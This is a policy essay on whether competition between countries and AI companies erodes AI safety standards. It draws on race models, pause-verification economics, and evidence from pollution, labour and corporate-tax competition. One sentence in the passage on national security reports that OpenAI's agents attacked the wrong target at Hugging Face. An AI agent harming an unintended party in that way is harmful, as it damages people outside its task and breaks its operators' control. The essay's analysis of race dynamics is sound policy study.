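Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must abandon safety oversight to win the AI race. In his account, abandoning oversight is supposed to bring a durable technological lead, faster innovation and greater national security. He argues that all three promises are false.

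Abiri's evidence that leads are short comes mainly from Stanford's AI Index for 2025. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment that year, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the narrowing to falling costs, openly published models and researchers who take their knowledge to new jobs.

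These figures are dated, and a test understates the gap once both sides score near the maximum. A better reply is that a short lead might be enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. If that continues, a developer six months ahead could pull further away every month. Abiri himself allows that the sacrifice might be rational if a single year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits. But nobody has shown that it would, and the same acceleration would leave people less time to notice a system escaping their control.

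Abiri disputes the promise that looser regulation speeds up innovation, citing cases in which regulation and speed went together. For example, a British scheme that lets financial firms test products under supervision cut average authorisation time by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022, as the regulator gained more resources and had to meet fixed deadlines.

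These cases compare one way of regulating with another. A well-funded drug regulator works faster than a poorly funded one, but companies could sell drugs even sooner with no review. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules slow firms down, and says that the Dodd-Frank Act, an American banking law, raised the sector's costs by more than 50 billion dollars a year. He therefore shows that safety rules need not be expensive, but the cost of any particular rule has to be measured.

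Abiri is more persuasive when he argues that Chinese developers are regulated too. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, including security assessments before release, and Baidu had to hold back its chatbot Ernie Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it. So Sacks was wrong to assume that Chinese developers carried no comparable burden. The example also weakens Abiri's claim that oversight is a small burden, since six months is a long delay in this field, though he reports that most leading Chinese models later passed their assessments within weeks.

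China's rules are partly about political content, and require models to respect "core socialist values". This focus hardly affects competition, because a delay sets Baidu back just as much whatever the regulator is testing for. But a censorship test does nothing to protect people abroad from a cyberattack. China has also loosened its rules to help its industry. The final 2023 measures dropped the draft's general licensing requirement.

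The promise of national security matters most because advocates use it to justify the risks. Abiri expects deregulation to make a country less safe. In the near term it would spread tools for cyberattacks and misinformation, and later it would help small groups build biological weapons. He fears that competing countries would eventually deploy systems nobody could control. Because the technology spreads quickly, rivals would soon have the same dangerous capabilities as the country that rushed to develop them.

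An advocate of speed can answer that the dangerous capabilities are coming anyway, so it is better to have good defences first. Amodei makes the related point that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools against those that others build carelessly or use maliciously. This is a good reason to want capable models in responsible hands, but a weak reason to skip the tests, because a defender also needs to know that its own system won't attack the wrong target, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

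Experts tend to share Abiri's worry about racing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about harms over the next five years. They estimated a 16.6% chance that competition between developers or states would lead to catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage, if organisations took no further precautions. With practical precautions, the estimate fell to 10% or less. The exact numbers deserve little trust because they are opinions rather than measured frequencies, but the experts ranked competition among the five most severe of 24 risks.

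### Using the same facts to argue for a common rule

Someone can accept that safety rules cost money and that rivals gain by escaping them, and still oppose leaving the standard, because getting the rivals to follow the same rule would also remove the disadvantage. Axios describes the AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slowed down.

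Employees of the leading companies reasoned this way in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of 28 July 2026. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they did not call for a pause and argued that no single company or country can slow things down alone. They wanted "the option to buy time", as quoted in Reece (2026).

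*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the statement's signatories included senior executives. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reports that within a day the statement had 1,224 signatories and the endorsement of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Sixteen months earlier, OpenAI had used foreign competition as an argument against state AI laws. The two positions are compatible, since a company that fears being the only one to slow down has good reason to want a rule for everyone.

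Amodei's essay of September 2026 turns the idea into a three-step plan. First, each frontier company gives independent evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. He thinks even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

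He accepts most of the strategic version, including the claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but rejects the premise that no milder measure would work. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to protect the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, guarding models against theft, and acting against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. If these measures work, the United States can keep both its safety rules and its lead. In November he went further and proposed legislation that would include audits and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

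China is the obvious obstacle to a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sacks doubts China would join and that Trump rejected the slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development through technological barriers. Amodei's support for chip controls makes that charge easy to make, and the controls, which protect the American lead, may well make Beijing less willing to accept a common rule. The American and Chinese governments have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

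A rule that doesn't bind China could still help considerably. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other as well as with Chinese developers, and an American law could slow both companies equally, so that neither would fall behind the other by testing properly. Competition from China would limit how much such a law could slow them. If Sacks's estimate is right, American developers could spend a few months of their lead on safeguards and still be ahead.

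## When should competition between jurisdictions be expected to lower standards?

Competition lowers standards when a government can win business by loosening a rule and bears too little of the resulting harm to hold back. Lawyers and economists have argued for fifty years over how often both conditions hold. Most of them wrote about American states, but their assumptions also help predict what will happen to AI safety rules.

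### Company law and pollution

An American company can incorporate in any state, regardless of where it does business, and the law of the state it chooses governs relations between its managers and shareholders. Many of the largest companies choose Delaware, which earns substantial fees and taxes from them. William Cary, a former chairman of the federal securities regulator, argued in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974) that Delaware won this business by writing rules that favoured managers over shareholders. He expected other states to follow, and called for federal minimum standards. Cary was describing a race to the bottom, in which jurisdictions loosen their rules one after another until all have weaker rules than they would have chosen together.

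Ralph Winter replied in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1977) that if Delaware's law let managers enrich themselves, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would then find it harder to raise money and would fall behind their competitors. Managers therefore have a reason to pick a state whose laws investors like, and states have a reason to pass such laws.

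Winter's reply works only if the people harmed by a lax rule can penalize the company. Shareholders can, at least partly, by refusing to buy its shares. Hospital patients hurt by a cyberattack have nothing to withhold from the developer of the AI model used in it. So even if Winter was right about company law, his argument gives little reason to expect competition to preserve AI safety standards.

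The wider case for competition began with Charles Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), which imagined people moving to whichever of many towns had the taxes and services that suited them best. Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab extended the idea to firms and pollution in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988). In their model, a looser pollution limit attracts capital, which raises local wages, but the same residents breathe the dirtier air. If all the voters are similar workers, they choose the limit at which slightly cleaner air is worth exactly the wages they would lose to get it, which is also the best limit for society.

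The law professor Richard Revesz used this result in *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992) to attack a common argument for federal environmental law. He added that a federal limit on pollution would not end the competition for industry, since states could cut taxes or weaken other protections instead.

The efficient outcome depends above all on the harm staying inside the jurisdiction that permits it. Revesz accepted this and treated pollution that crosses state lines as a separate, valid reason for federal rules. Jurisdictions must also be too small to affect what capital earns elsewhere. Residents must understand the risks they accept, and governments must serve residents rather than companies and have a source of revenue other than taxes on mobile firms. Oates and Schwab found that standards become distorted when governments tax capital or when residents' interests differ.

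These assumptions fit AI badly. Cyberattacks cross borders, experts disagree about the risks, and so few jurisdictions host frontier developers that one of them could win or lose a large part of the industry. Revesz's point about other forms of competition also applies to AI, but it is less discouraging there. If governments that share a safety standard compete by offering cheap electricity, hospital patients abroad are better off than if the same governments had competed by dropping tests.

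### A game with two jurisdictions

A small example shows how these conditions work together. Two jurisdictions each choose a strict or a lax AI safety rule. A strict rule costs the jurisdiction that adopts it $2 billion a year. If only one is strict, business worth $3 billion a year moves from the strict one to the lax one. Each lax jurisdiction also causes expected harm of $*h* billion a year to itself and the same amount to the other.

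With *h* = 4 the results are as follows, with A's result first in each cell.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | −2, −2 | −9, −1 |
| **A is lax** | −1, −9 | −8, −8 |

If only A is lax, it gains 3 in business and suffers 4 in harm, for a total of −1. B loses 2 from its rule and 3 in business, and suffers 4 in harm, for a total of −9. If both are lax, each suffers 4 in harm from its own laxity and 4 from the other's, for a total of −8.

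A does better with lax rules whatever B does. It gets −1 instead of −2 if B is strict, and −8 instead of −9 if B is lax. B is in the same position, so both choose lax rules and get −8, although each would have got −2 if both had chosen strict rules.

With *h* = 6, there is no race, because each jurisdiction does better by staying strict whatever the other does. Going lax gets it −3 rather than −2 if the other is strict, and −12 rather than −11 if the other is lax. A government in this position has no good competitiveness argument for going lax, because the business it would win is worth less than the harm it would do to its own people.

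A government that goes lax saves 2 in costs and improves its share of business by 3, either by taking business from the other or by no longer losing it. Its own laxity harms it by *h*, so it goes lax whenever *h* is below 5. When both are lax, each saves 2 but suffers 2*h* in harm, so both would be better off with strict rules if *h* is above 1. A race to the bottom therefore happens when *h* is between 1 and 5. Below 1, both go lax and are right to, because the rule costs more than the harm it prevents.

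The example assumes that harm falls equally at home and abroad. More generally, let a strict rule cost *c*, let the business that moves be worth *t*, and let a lax rule cause harm *d* at home and *x* abroad. A race happens when *d* is greater than *c* − *x* but less than *c* + *t*. This range widens as more business can move and as more of the harm falls on foreigners. If *t* and *x* are both zero, the range vanishes and governments choose well on their own, as Revesz expected. If business can move, a race can happen even when all the harm stays at home. With *c* = 2, *t* = 3 and *x* = 0, it happens whenever *d* is between 2 and 5.

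Because *h* is an expected harm, a value of 4 could represent a 4% chance of losing 100. A government with the same costs and the same rival would stay strict if it put the chance at 6%. Better evidence about the risk could therefore do as much as a treaty to keep a government from leaving the standard.

Governments can also change the payoffs with a market access condition, a rule that lets in foreign products or firms only if they, or their home jurisdiction, meet a standard. Suppose *h* is 4 again, and a lax jurisdiction that sells into a strict market incurs a penalty of 2. Going lax alone now gives −3 instead of −1, so each stays strict as long as the other does. (Any penalty above 1 would be enough.) If both are already lax, the condition can't restore the standard, because neither has a strict market in which to penalise the other, and a government that turned strict alone would fall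 from −8 to −9.

Real governments also choose more than once. Suppose each threatens to lower its standard permanently once another does, so that a government that breaks away gains 1 in the first year and loses 6 in every later year. Staying strict is then better for any government that gives next year more than a seventh of the weight it gives this year. Few governments care less about the future than that, so repetition ought to prevent most races. But the threat works only if the others see the departure in time to respond and the damage done in the meantime isn't permanent, and both conditions are doubtful for AI.

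### When standards rise instead

Competition can also raise standards. Federal law let California set stricter limits on vehicle emissions than the rest of the United States. Carmakers did not want to lose such a large market, so they built cleaner cars. David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). Once a company has paid to meet a strict rule abroad, the same rule at home costs it little and may hurt its rivals. German carmakers that exported to America therefore had a reason to accept stricter European limits.

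In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Anu Bradford described how EU rules often spread without any foreign government adopting them, because companies find it cheaper to follow one strict rule everywhere. Bradford set five conditions for this. The market must be large, its regulators capable and its rules strict. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, and companies must find it impractical to make separate versions for different markets.

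The EU is a large market, and its duties on developers of the most powerful models are fairly strict. Whether it can enforce them is less certain, as the delay to its high-risk rules suggests. European users won't move away to escape a rule on products, but a developer can train its models elsewhere.

Whether a developer can make a separate European version of its product depends on the rule. It can easily switch labels, age checks and some filters on or off according to a user's location, but training a second frontier model for less strict markets would be extremely expensive. Safety tests also produce knowledge that a developer can use everywhere. EU rules on the model itself should therefore spread beyond Europe more readily than rules on how a product looks or behaves there.

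A developer can also stay out of Europe. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold note that Apple switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them, but that Meta and Apple cited legal uncertainty when they delayed or withheld their latest AI models in Europe. Staying away would protect Europeans from a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not from a cyberattack, since criminals elsewhere can use a model that no European can buy. A market access condition also doesn't restrain a developer that uses a dangerous model only internally. Upward pressure is therefore weakest against the cross-border harms that most need a shared standard.

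### Four regimes that could emerge

Lancieri and colleagues treat regulation as a game in which governments and companies respond to each other. A government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either steps up enforcement or tolerates it. Finally, companies may leave the market. The result can be no regulation, compliance with adapted products, partial evasion, or withdrawal.

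When many countries play this game at once, the authors expect one of four global regimes:

- **Multiple local regimes.** Countries keep different rules and tolerate some evasion. This can work well if compliance is cheap and companies gain little from operating on a large scale.
- **International harmonisation.** Differences become so costly that governments agree on common rules or recognise each other's. Companies may support this to keep their global markets.
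- **Unilateral imposition.** One powerful jurisdiction sets a strict rule and companies follow it everywhere, as in the Brussels effect.
- **Global fragmentation.** Countries insist on their own rules at any cost, and companies have to build separate products or abandon some markets.

Choosing between these regimes involves what Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes as a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage and fragmentation. If a country accepts foreign products under foreign rules, it encourages companies to operate from wherever the rules are loosest, but if it insists on its own rules, it loses some of the benefits of a global market. Countries with similar interests may therefore form clubs with harmonised rules, though high stakes and differing interests push countries towards isolation.

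Lancieri and colleagues predicted fragmentation, with selective cooperation among allies, and considered both global harmonisation and a Brussels effect unlikely in the short to medium term. Their framework doesn't quantify the choices, so the prediction rests largely on their reading of politics. It has held up reasonably well, since the Paris signatories, WAICO and Pax Silica all look like clubs.

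They also warn that companies could bring about harmonisation by persuading governments everywhere to regulate lightly. The Carolina Principles that the United States offered the G20 would go some way towards this. A common rule can therefore be as weak as the standards a race to the bottom would produce, so agreement between governments does not prove that they have avoided one.

### Models of AI races

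*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) presents a model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. They differ in skill, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team wins, and the less care it took, the more likely a disaster is. Danger can rise with the number of teams and with their enmity, meaning how much each would hate to see another win. It rises most when risk-taking matters more than skill.

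Armstrong and his co-authors also found that danger in their model increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a stronger reason to take less care over safety. But each team chooses only once, so none can slow down in response to a rival's restraint.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change their speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate *β*. The results depend on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how dangerous it is to race:

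- If it is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. Lasting restraint is not.
- If it is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and restraint are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

For example, if *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The gap between them comes entirely from *β*, the profit that each firm takes from the other. *β* makes a race possible, as the business that moves does in the two-jurisdiction game. Unlike the jurisdictions in that game, these firms watch each other and respond. Between the two thresholds, each can hold back because it knows that the other will race if it doesn't.

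That makes secrecy dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see a rival's new model only when the rival deploys it. If safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm that races in secret for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone reacts. For intermediate risks, firms keep holding back only if the delay before rivals find out is short enough. An independent evaluator inside each company could shorten that delay.

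The earlier *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines trust between firms. In its model, a firm that stops can't restart, and some firms might be of a type that never stops. If firms strongly suspect each other of being that type, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or keep racing until disaster. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it also reduces what each firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first. Armstrong and his co-authors' warning about information is compatible with this, since it concerns knowing a rival's strength before making a single choice, which can encourage risk. Seeing a rival's conduct in time to respond usually makes restraint easier.

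Both models are about profit-seeking firms, but the authors think the results might extend to competition between the United States and China. Governments should find restraint somewhat easier if they care about deaths as well as lost profits, but they may also value military power, which the profit formula leaves out.

The economist Li Gan (2026) estimates the benefits of a common rule in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The paper models three companies moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, companies that race get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If only one company adopts the same limit, its rivals also slow down somewhat, and the chance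 falls from 75% to 57%.

In this model, restraint by one company achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would, so the result doesn't support the claim that acting alone is pointless. The type of rule also matters. If every company raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power but remained free to race, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, because the companies would also put more into making their models stronger. If they also shared a common limit on speed, the chance would be 4%.

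These percentages rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusts the strength of competition until the companies race at the assumed speed. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the common rule reduces it to about 4%, a much smaller gain. The model also omits customers' losses from waiting longer for better AI.

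*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to the problem that governments face. It models one country that leads another by six months. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it had been learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. Both figures are again inputs from the AI Futures Project, and they imply that 81% of the follower's progress initially comes from the leader. If the follower did more of its own research, it would catch up sooner.

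If both countries race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces it to 29%, and a 12-month pause by both reduces it to 27%. On these numbers, a leading country could greatly reduce the risk by itself, but it would use up its whole lead, and only a mutual pause could safely last longer. The figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches the final stage. The alternative is that each country must complete the dangerous period separately, and nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. With a 24-month mutual pause, the chance of catastrophe is 7% under the first assumption and 79% under the second.

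A mutual pause can hold only if countries resist the temptation to cheat. In Gan's example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both respect the pause, 3.2 if it advances in secret without being caught, and 1 if the other catches it in time and the race resumes. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to remove the gain from cheating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated could catch up faster each month, leaving inspectors less time to detect it. After 18.9 months, adequate monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. Gan admits that some of the values behind these payoffs are not based on evidence, so the exact dates mean little. It is more credible that a standard that restrains development needs stricter checks the longer it lasts.

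### An experiment on falling behind

People don't always behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward by 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5 steps and usually earned more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The winner received a prize worth £2.

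Unsafe choices also increased the chance that a winner would lose everything. For someone who always chose unsafe development, this chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players in these groups chose unsafe development in 64%, 56% and 56% of later rounds respectively. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found practically no difference. The 10% group behaved less safely, but the effect was small to moderate (about a third of a standard deviation), and the researchers added that group only after seeing how the others behaved. A player's general appetite for risk did not predict unsafe choices.

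The size of the risk may have mattered so little partly because a lead of just half a step was enough to win the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, a player facing an always-safe rival over nine rounds could get that lead with a single unsafe choice, which carried a 10% risk of losing everything.

The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players, and it is fragile. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) and was no longer significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development.

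The evidence that players copied each other is better. Among players who had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafely. But in an analysis that allowed some pairs to be riskier than others from the start, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

The experiment is weak evidence about governments, which decide through ministries and parliaments, over months, with far more than £2 at stake. The game also left out harm to others, including the cross-border harm that makes AI safety a shared problem. An unsafe player risked only their own winnings, and two unsafe players earned more per round than two safe ones. Finally, every player had a rival, so the experiment couldn't show whether competition itself makes people less careful. Testing that would require a comparison with players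 who develop the technology alone.

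## Did competition lower standards in environmental, labour and tax policy?

Governments have competed for factories, jobs and company profits for decades, so researchers have a long record to study. They have found fairly clear evidence that competition lowered corporate taxes, signs that it weakened workers' rights, and mixed results on pollution. The differences between these fields help predict how competition would affect a shared AI safety standard.

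### What a study has to show

Anyone who claims that competition lowered a standard needs evidence that governments respond to their rivals' policies, that they respond more strongly to laxer rivals than to stricter ones, and that firms move because of differences in policy. If governments follow stricter rivals just as readily, competition may raise standards as often as it lowers them. If firms don't move in response to the rules, loosening them attracts no business, although a government may still try it if it believes that firms will come.

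To measure the response, researchers usually estimate an equation of this kind:

own policy = *δ* × (average of rivals' policies) + effects of the jurisdiction's own circumstances

If *δ* is 0.5, a state carries out 5 fewer inspections per thousand factories when its rivals carry out 10 fewer. Researchers can estimate *δ* separately for laxer and stricter rivals. A race to the bottom requires *δ* to be larger for laxer rivals.

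A positive *δ* can also appear when nobody is competing. Suppose steel prices collapse, tax revenue falls in Ohio and Indiana, and both states lay off inspectors. Inspections fall together although neither state was watching the other. Researchers can correct for events that affect every state in the same year, such as a cut in federal grants, but that correction doesn't remove the effect of a regional slump. In a conference paper, *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (2007), the political scientist David Konisky discusses this problem and a second one, that rivals influence each other at the same time. His solution is to predict the rivals' enforcement from their income, population, population density and urbanisation, and then check whether a state responds to the predicted part. This works only if those traits affect the state solely through its rivals'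 enforcement.

### Do polluting firms move?

A pollution haven is a country that attracts dirty industry through lax rules. For years economists found little evidence of such havens, and some found that industries with high pollution costs were leading exporters. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, argued that the earlier methods had hidden the effect. They studied US trade with Canada and Mexico in about 130 manufacturing sectors from 1977 to 1986, when US pollution rules were tightening quickly.

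Oddly, a simple comparison of sectors showed that the United States tended to import clean goods from Mexico, where pollution rules were presumably lax, and dirty goods from Canada, where they were presumably strict. This was probably because Mexico had cheap labour and Canada had natural resources, both of which mattered more than pollution rules. Levinson and Taylor therefore looked at changes within each sector over time. They also used the location of industries across American states to isolate changes in pollution costs that were unrelated to trade.

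With both corrections, a 1% rise in a sector's pollution-control costs was associated with a 0.4% rise in net imports from Mexico and a 0.6% rise in those from Canada. For the average sector, that decade's cost increases added about $14 million a year to net imports from Mexico and $79 million to those from Canada. These increases were roughly a tenth of the growth in two-way trade.

Pollution control cost the average sector 1.22% of value added (the value of its output minus bought-in materials), but the figure ranged from 0.025% for periodical publishing to 11.8% for the smelting of metals such as copper. In the 20 sectors where costs rose most, a simpler version of the estimate implies extra net imports from Canada equal to about half the growth in trade, though Levinson and Taylor caution against applying an average effect to such extreme cases. Their location data also failed a standard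 statistical test of whether location affects trade only through pollution costs, which makes the larger, corrected estimates less reliable.

Later work mostly finds that the effect is small. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviewed two decades of research and concluded that environmental rules can reduce trade, employment and productivity in the short run and influence where plants locate. These effects are concentrated in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, and are small compared with general trends in production. In one study of 42 countries, a 10% increase in the energy price gap between two trading partners raised imports by 0.2%, and energy prices explained only 0.01% of the variation in trade.

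Strict environmental rules have a much larger effect on where factories locate when there are looser rules nearby. Under the US Clean Air Act, counties that breach federal air-quality limits face stricter rules than their neighbours. Dechezleprêtre and Sato report that in New York State during the 1980s, this status cut the number of plants moving into a county by nearly 63%. Studies comparing whole states often found no effect, perhaps because states differ in many other ways that matter to factory owners. Another study estimated that the stricter counties lost 590,000 jobs over 15 years because of the same law. This was less than 0.5% of total US employment, and some of the jobs probably moved to neighbouring counties.

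In 2005 the EU started a carbon market, a standard that many European countries shared but their competitors abroad did not. It requires about 12,000 power stations and factories to hold permits for their emissions. The OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* reports that the market cut carbon emissions by 10% between 2005 and 2012, and that its effects on firms' economic performance were either insignificant or positive. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, concluded that people had exaggerated the danger to competitiveness. But governments gave industrial firms most of their permits free in those years. The case is therefore good evidence that a shared standard can survive outside competition when governments reduce its cost to firms, but weaker evidence that it can when firms bear the full cost.

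### Did American states enforce less?

Evidence that firms move does not show that governments loosened their rules to attract them. The best tests of whether they did come from American states, which are in a similar position to governments sharing an AI safety standard. Federal law sets minimum pollution rules and lets states enforce them. In 2003, state agencies carried out 96% of inspections under the Clean Water Act. A state can't adopt weaker rules, but it can inspect less often.

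Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, examined how states enforced federal rules on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. He measured enforcement by the number of inspections, and of penalties and other actions against violators, per regulated site. States clearly adjusted their enforcement in response to the states they competed with for investment. But they responded to stricter rivals as well as laxer ones, so the evidence fitted a race to the top about as well as a race to the bottom.

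In *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, Woods (2006) found that states adjusted their enforcement of surface mining rules when it was stricter than their competitors', but not when it was laxer, which is the pattern a race to the bottom would produce. Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet had found the opposite in manufacturers' pollution costs, where states followed rivals that had started out stricter.

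Konisky then tested whether the states most vulnerable to competition followed their rivals most closely, as they should if competition for business drives enforcement down. These were states with small or slow-growing economies, or with mobile or heavily polluting industries. Konisky found modest evidence of this pattern for small economies and little for the other groups. In some cases, only the least vulnerable states responded to their rivals. This is stronger evidence against a race to the bottom than the lack of a downward pattern, because it suggests that states may have been copying each other for reasons other than the loss of business.

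In a survey by Konisky, almost half of senior officials in state environmental agencies believed that enforcement was an important factor in where companies chose to build. He reported in *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument* that regulators were sensitive to how their decisions affected industry. A government can therefore feel pressure to loosen its rules even if few companies would leave.

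More recently, Konisky and Woods examined 35 years of state enforcement on surface mining and air pollution in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*. They found robust evidence that states respond to each other. Unlike in the 2007 study, the responses were lopsided, as expected in a race to the bottom. In surface mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents, perhaps because looser federal supervision gave states more room to compete.

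The later study only partly displaces the earlier one, because air pollution is the only field they share and Woods had already found a downward pattern in mining. The 2007 findings on water and hazardous waste may still hold. On air pollution, the later study deserves more weight because it covers more than twice as many years and shares an author with the earlier one. It also suggests that states still competed through enforcement despite federal minimum rules.

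### Workers' rights

Labour standards show the same gap between law and enforcement on a larger scale. *A race to the bottom in labor standards* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) covers 135 countries over 17 years. It uses an index built by the political scientist Layna Mosley, which counts violations of workers' rights to organise, bargain collectively and strike. The index scores laws separately from what governments and employers do.

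The study found that a country's labour standards tended to fall when standards fell elsewhere. The link was clearer for labour practices than for labour laws. A government that wants to attract a clothing manufacturer can stop protecting union organisers from dismissal without changing its labour code, so foreign customers and trade partners who read the code will see no difference. An earlier version of the study, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2011), found the same general link among 148 developing countries over 18 years, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one choice of countries.

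A positive link like this could come from countries following each other's improvements as well as their cuts, and the link alone doesn't show which happened more often. Common causes are also harder to rule out than in the American studies, because the countries differ so much. A debt crisis or a wave of military coups, for example, could weaken unions across a whole region without any competition for investment. The contrast between law and practice is slight evidence of competition, since governments looking for a quiet advantage would probably change practice first. But a debt crisis could also produce that contrast, by leaving ministries with fewer labour inspectors and the same laws.

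The index also leaves out wages, working hours and workplace safety. A country could restrict unions and still improve factory safety, so these results are about collective rights rather than working conditions in general.

### Corporate tax

The case that competition lowered standards is strongest for corporate tax. In *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (2008), Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano noted that the average rate in OECD countries fell from nearly 50% in the early 1980s to under 35% by 2001. Using data on 21 of these countries from 1982 to 1999, they estimated that a typical country cut its rate by about 0.7 percentage points when the average rate elsewhere fell by one point.

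Tax rates could have fallen together because governments adopted the same idea. Britain and the United States both cut their rates in the 1980s while removing deductions, and other finance ministries admired the reforms. Devereux and his co-authors tested this explanation by comparing countries that restricted capital movements with those that did not. Fashionable ideas can spread to either group, but a government that keeps capital from leaving has less need to match a rival's tax rate. They found that countries responded to each other's rates only when neither restricted capital movements. They also found that competition intensified as governments lifted capital controls, and that this could explain almost all of the fall in rates their model predicted.

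The test is imperfect because a government that opens its borders to capital may also favour low taxes. It still guards against common trends better than most of the environmental studies do. Governments also lost less revenue than they would have from the rate cuts alone, because they removed deductions and so taxed more of companies' profits.

Companies respond to tax rates partly by moving factories, but they can also move profits alone. A company might transfer its patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other subsidiaries pay that one to use them, while the engineers who developed the patented technology stay where they are.

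### The global minimum tax

In October 2021 more than 130 governments, including the United States, agreed to limit tax competition by setting a minimum rate. Multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million were to pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operated. The EU, Britain, Japan and others began applying the rules in 2024.

If a government refuses to join, the rules let other countries collect the missing tax. Suppose a French group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. The group owes a further €10 million, ignoring an allowance for staff and equipment. The low-tax country may collect this itself. If it doesn't, France can. If France had not adopted the rules either, other countries where the group operates could collect the money. A low rate therefore attracts little business from these groups, and the country that offers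 it gives up tax that others can collect.

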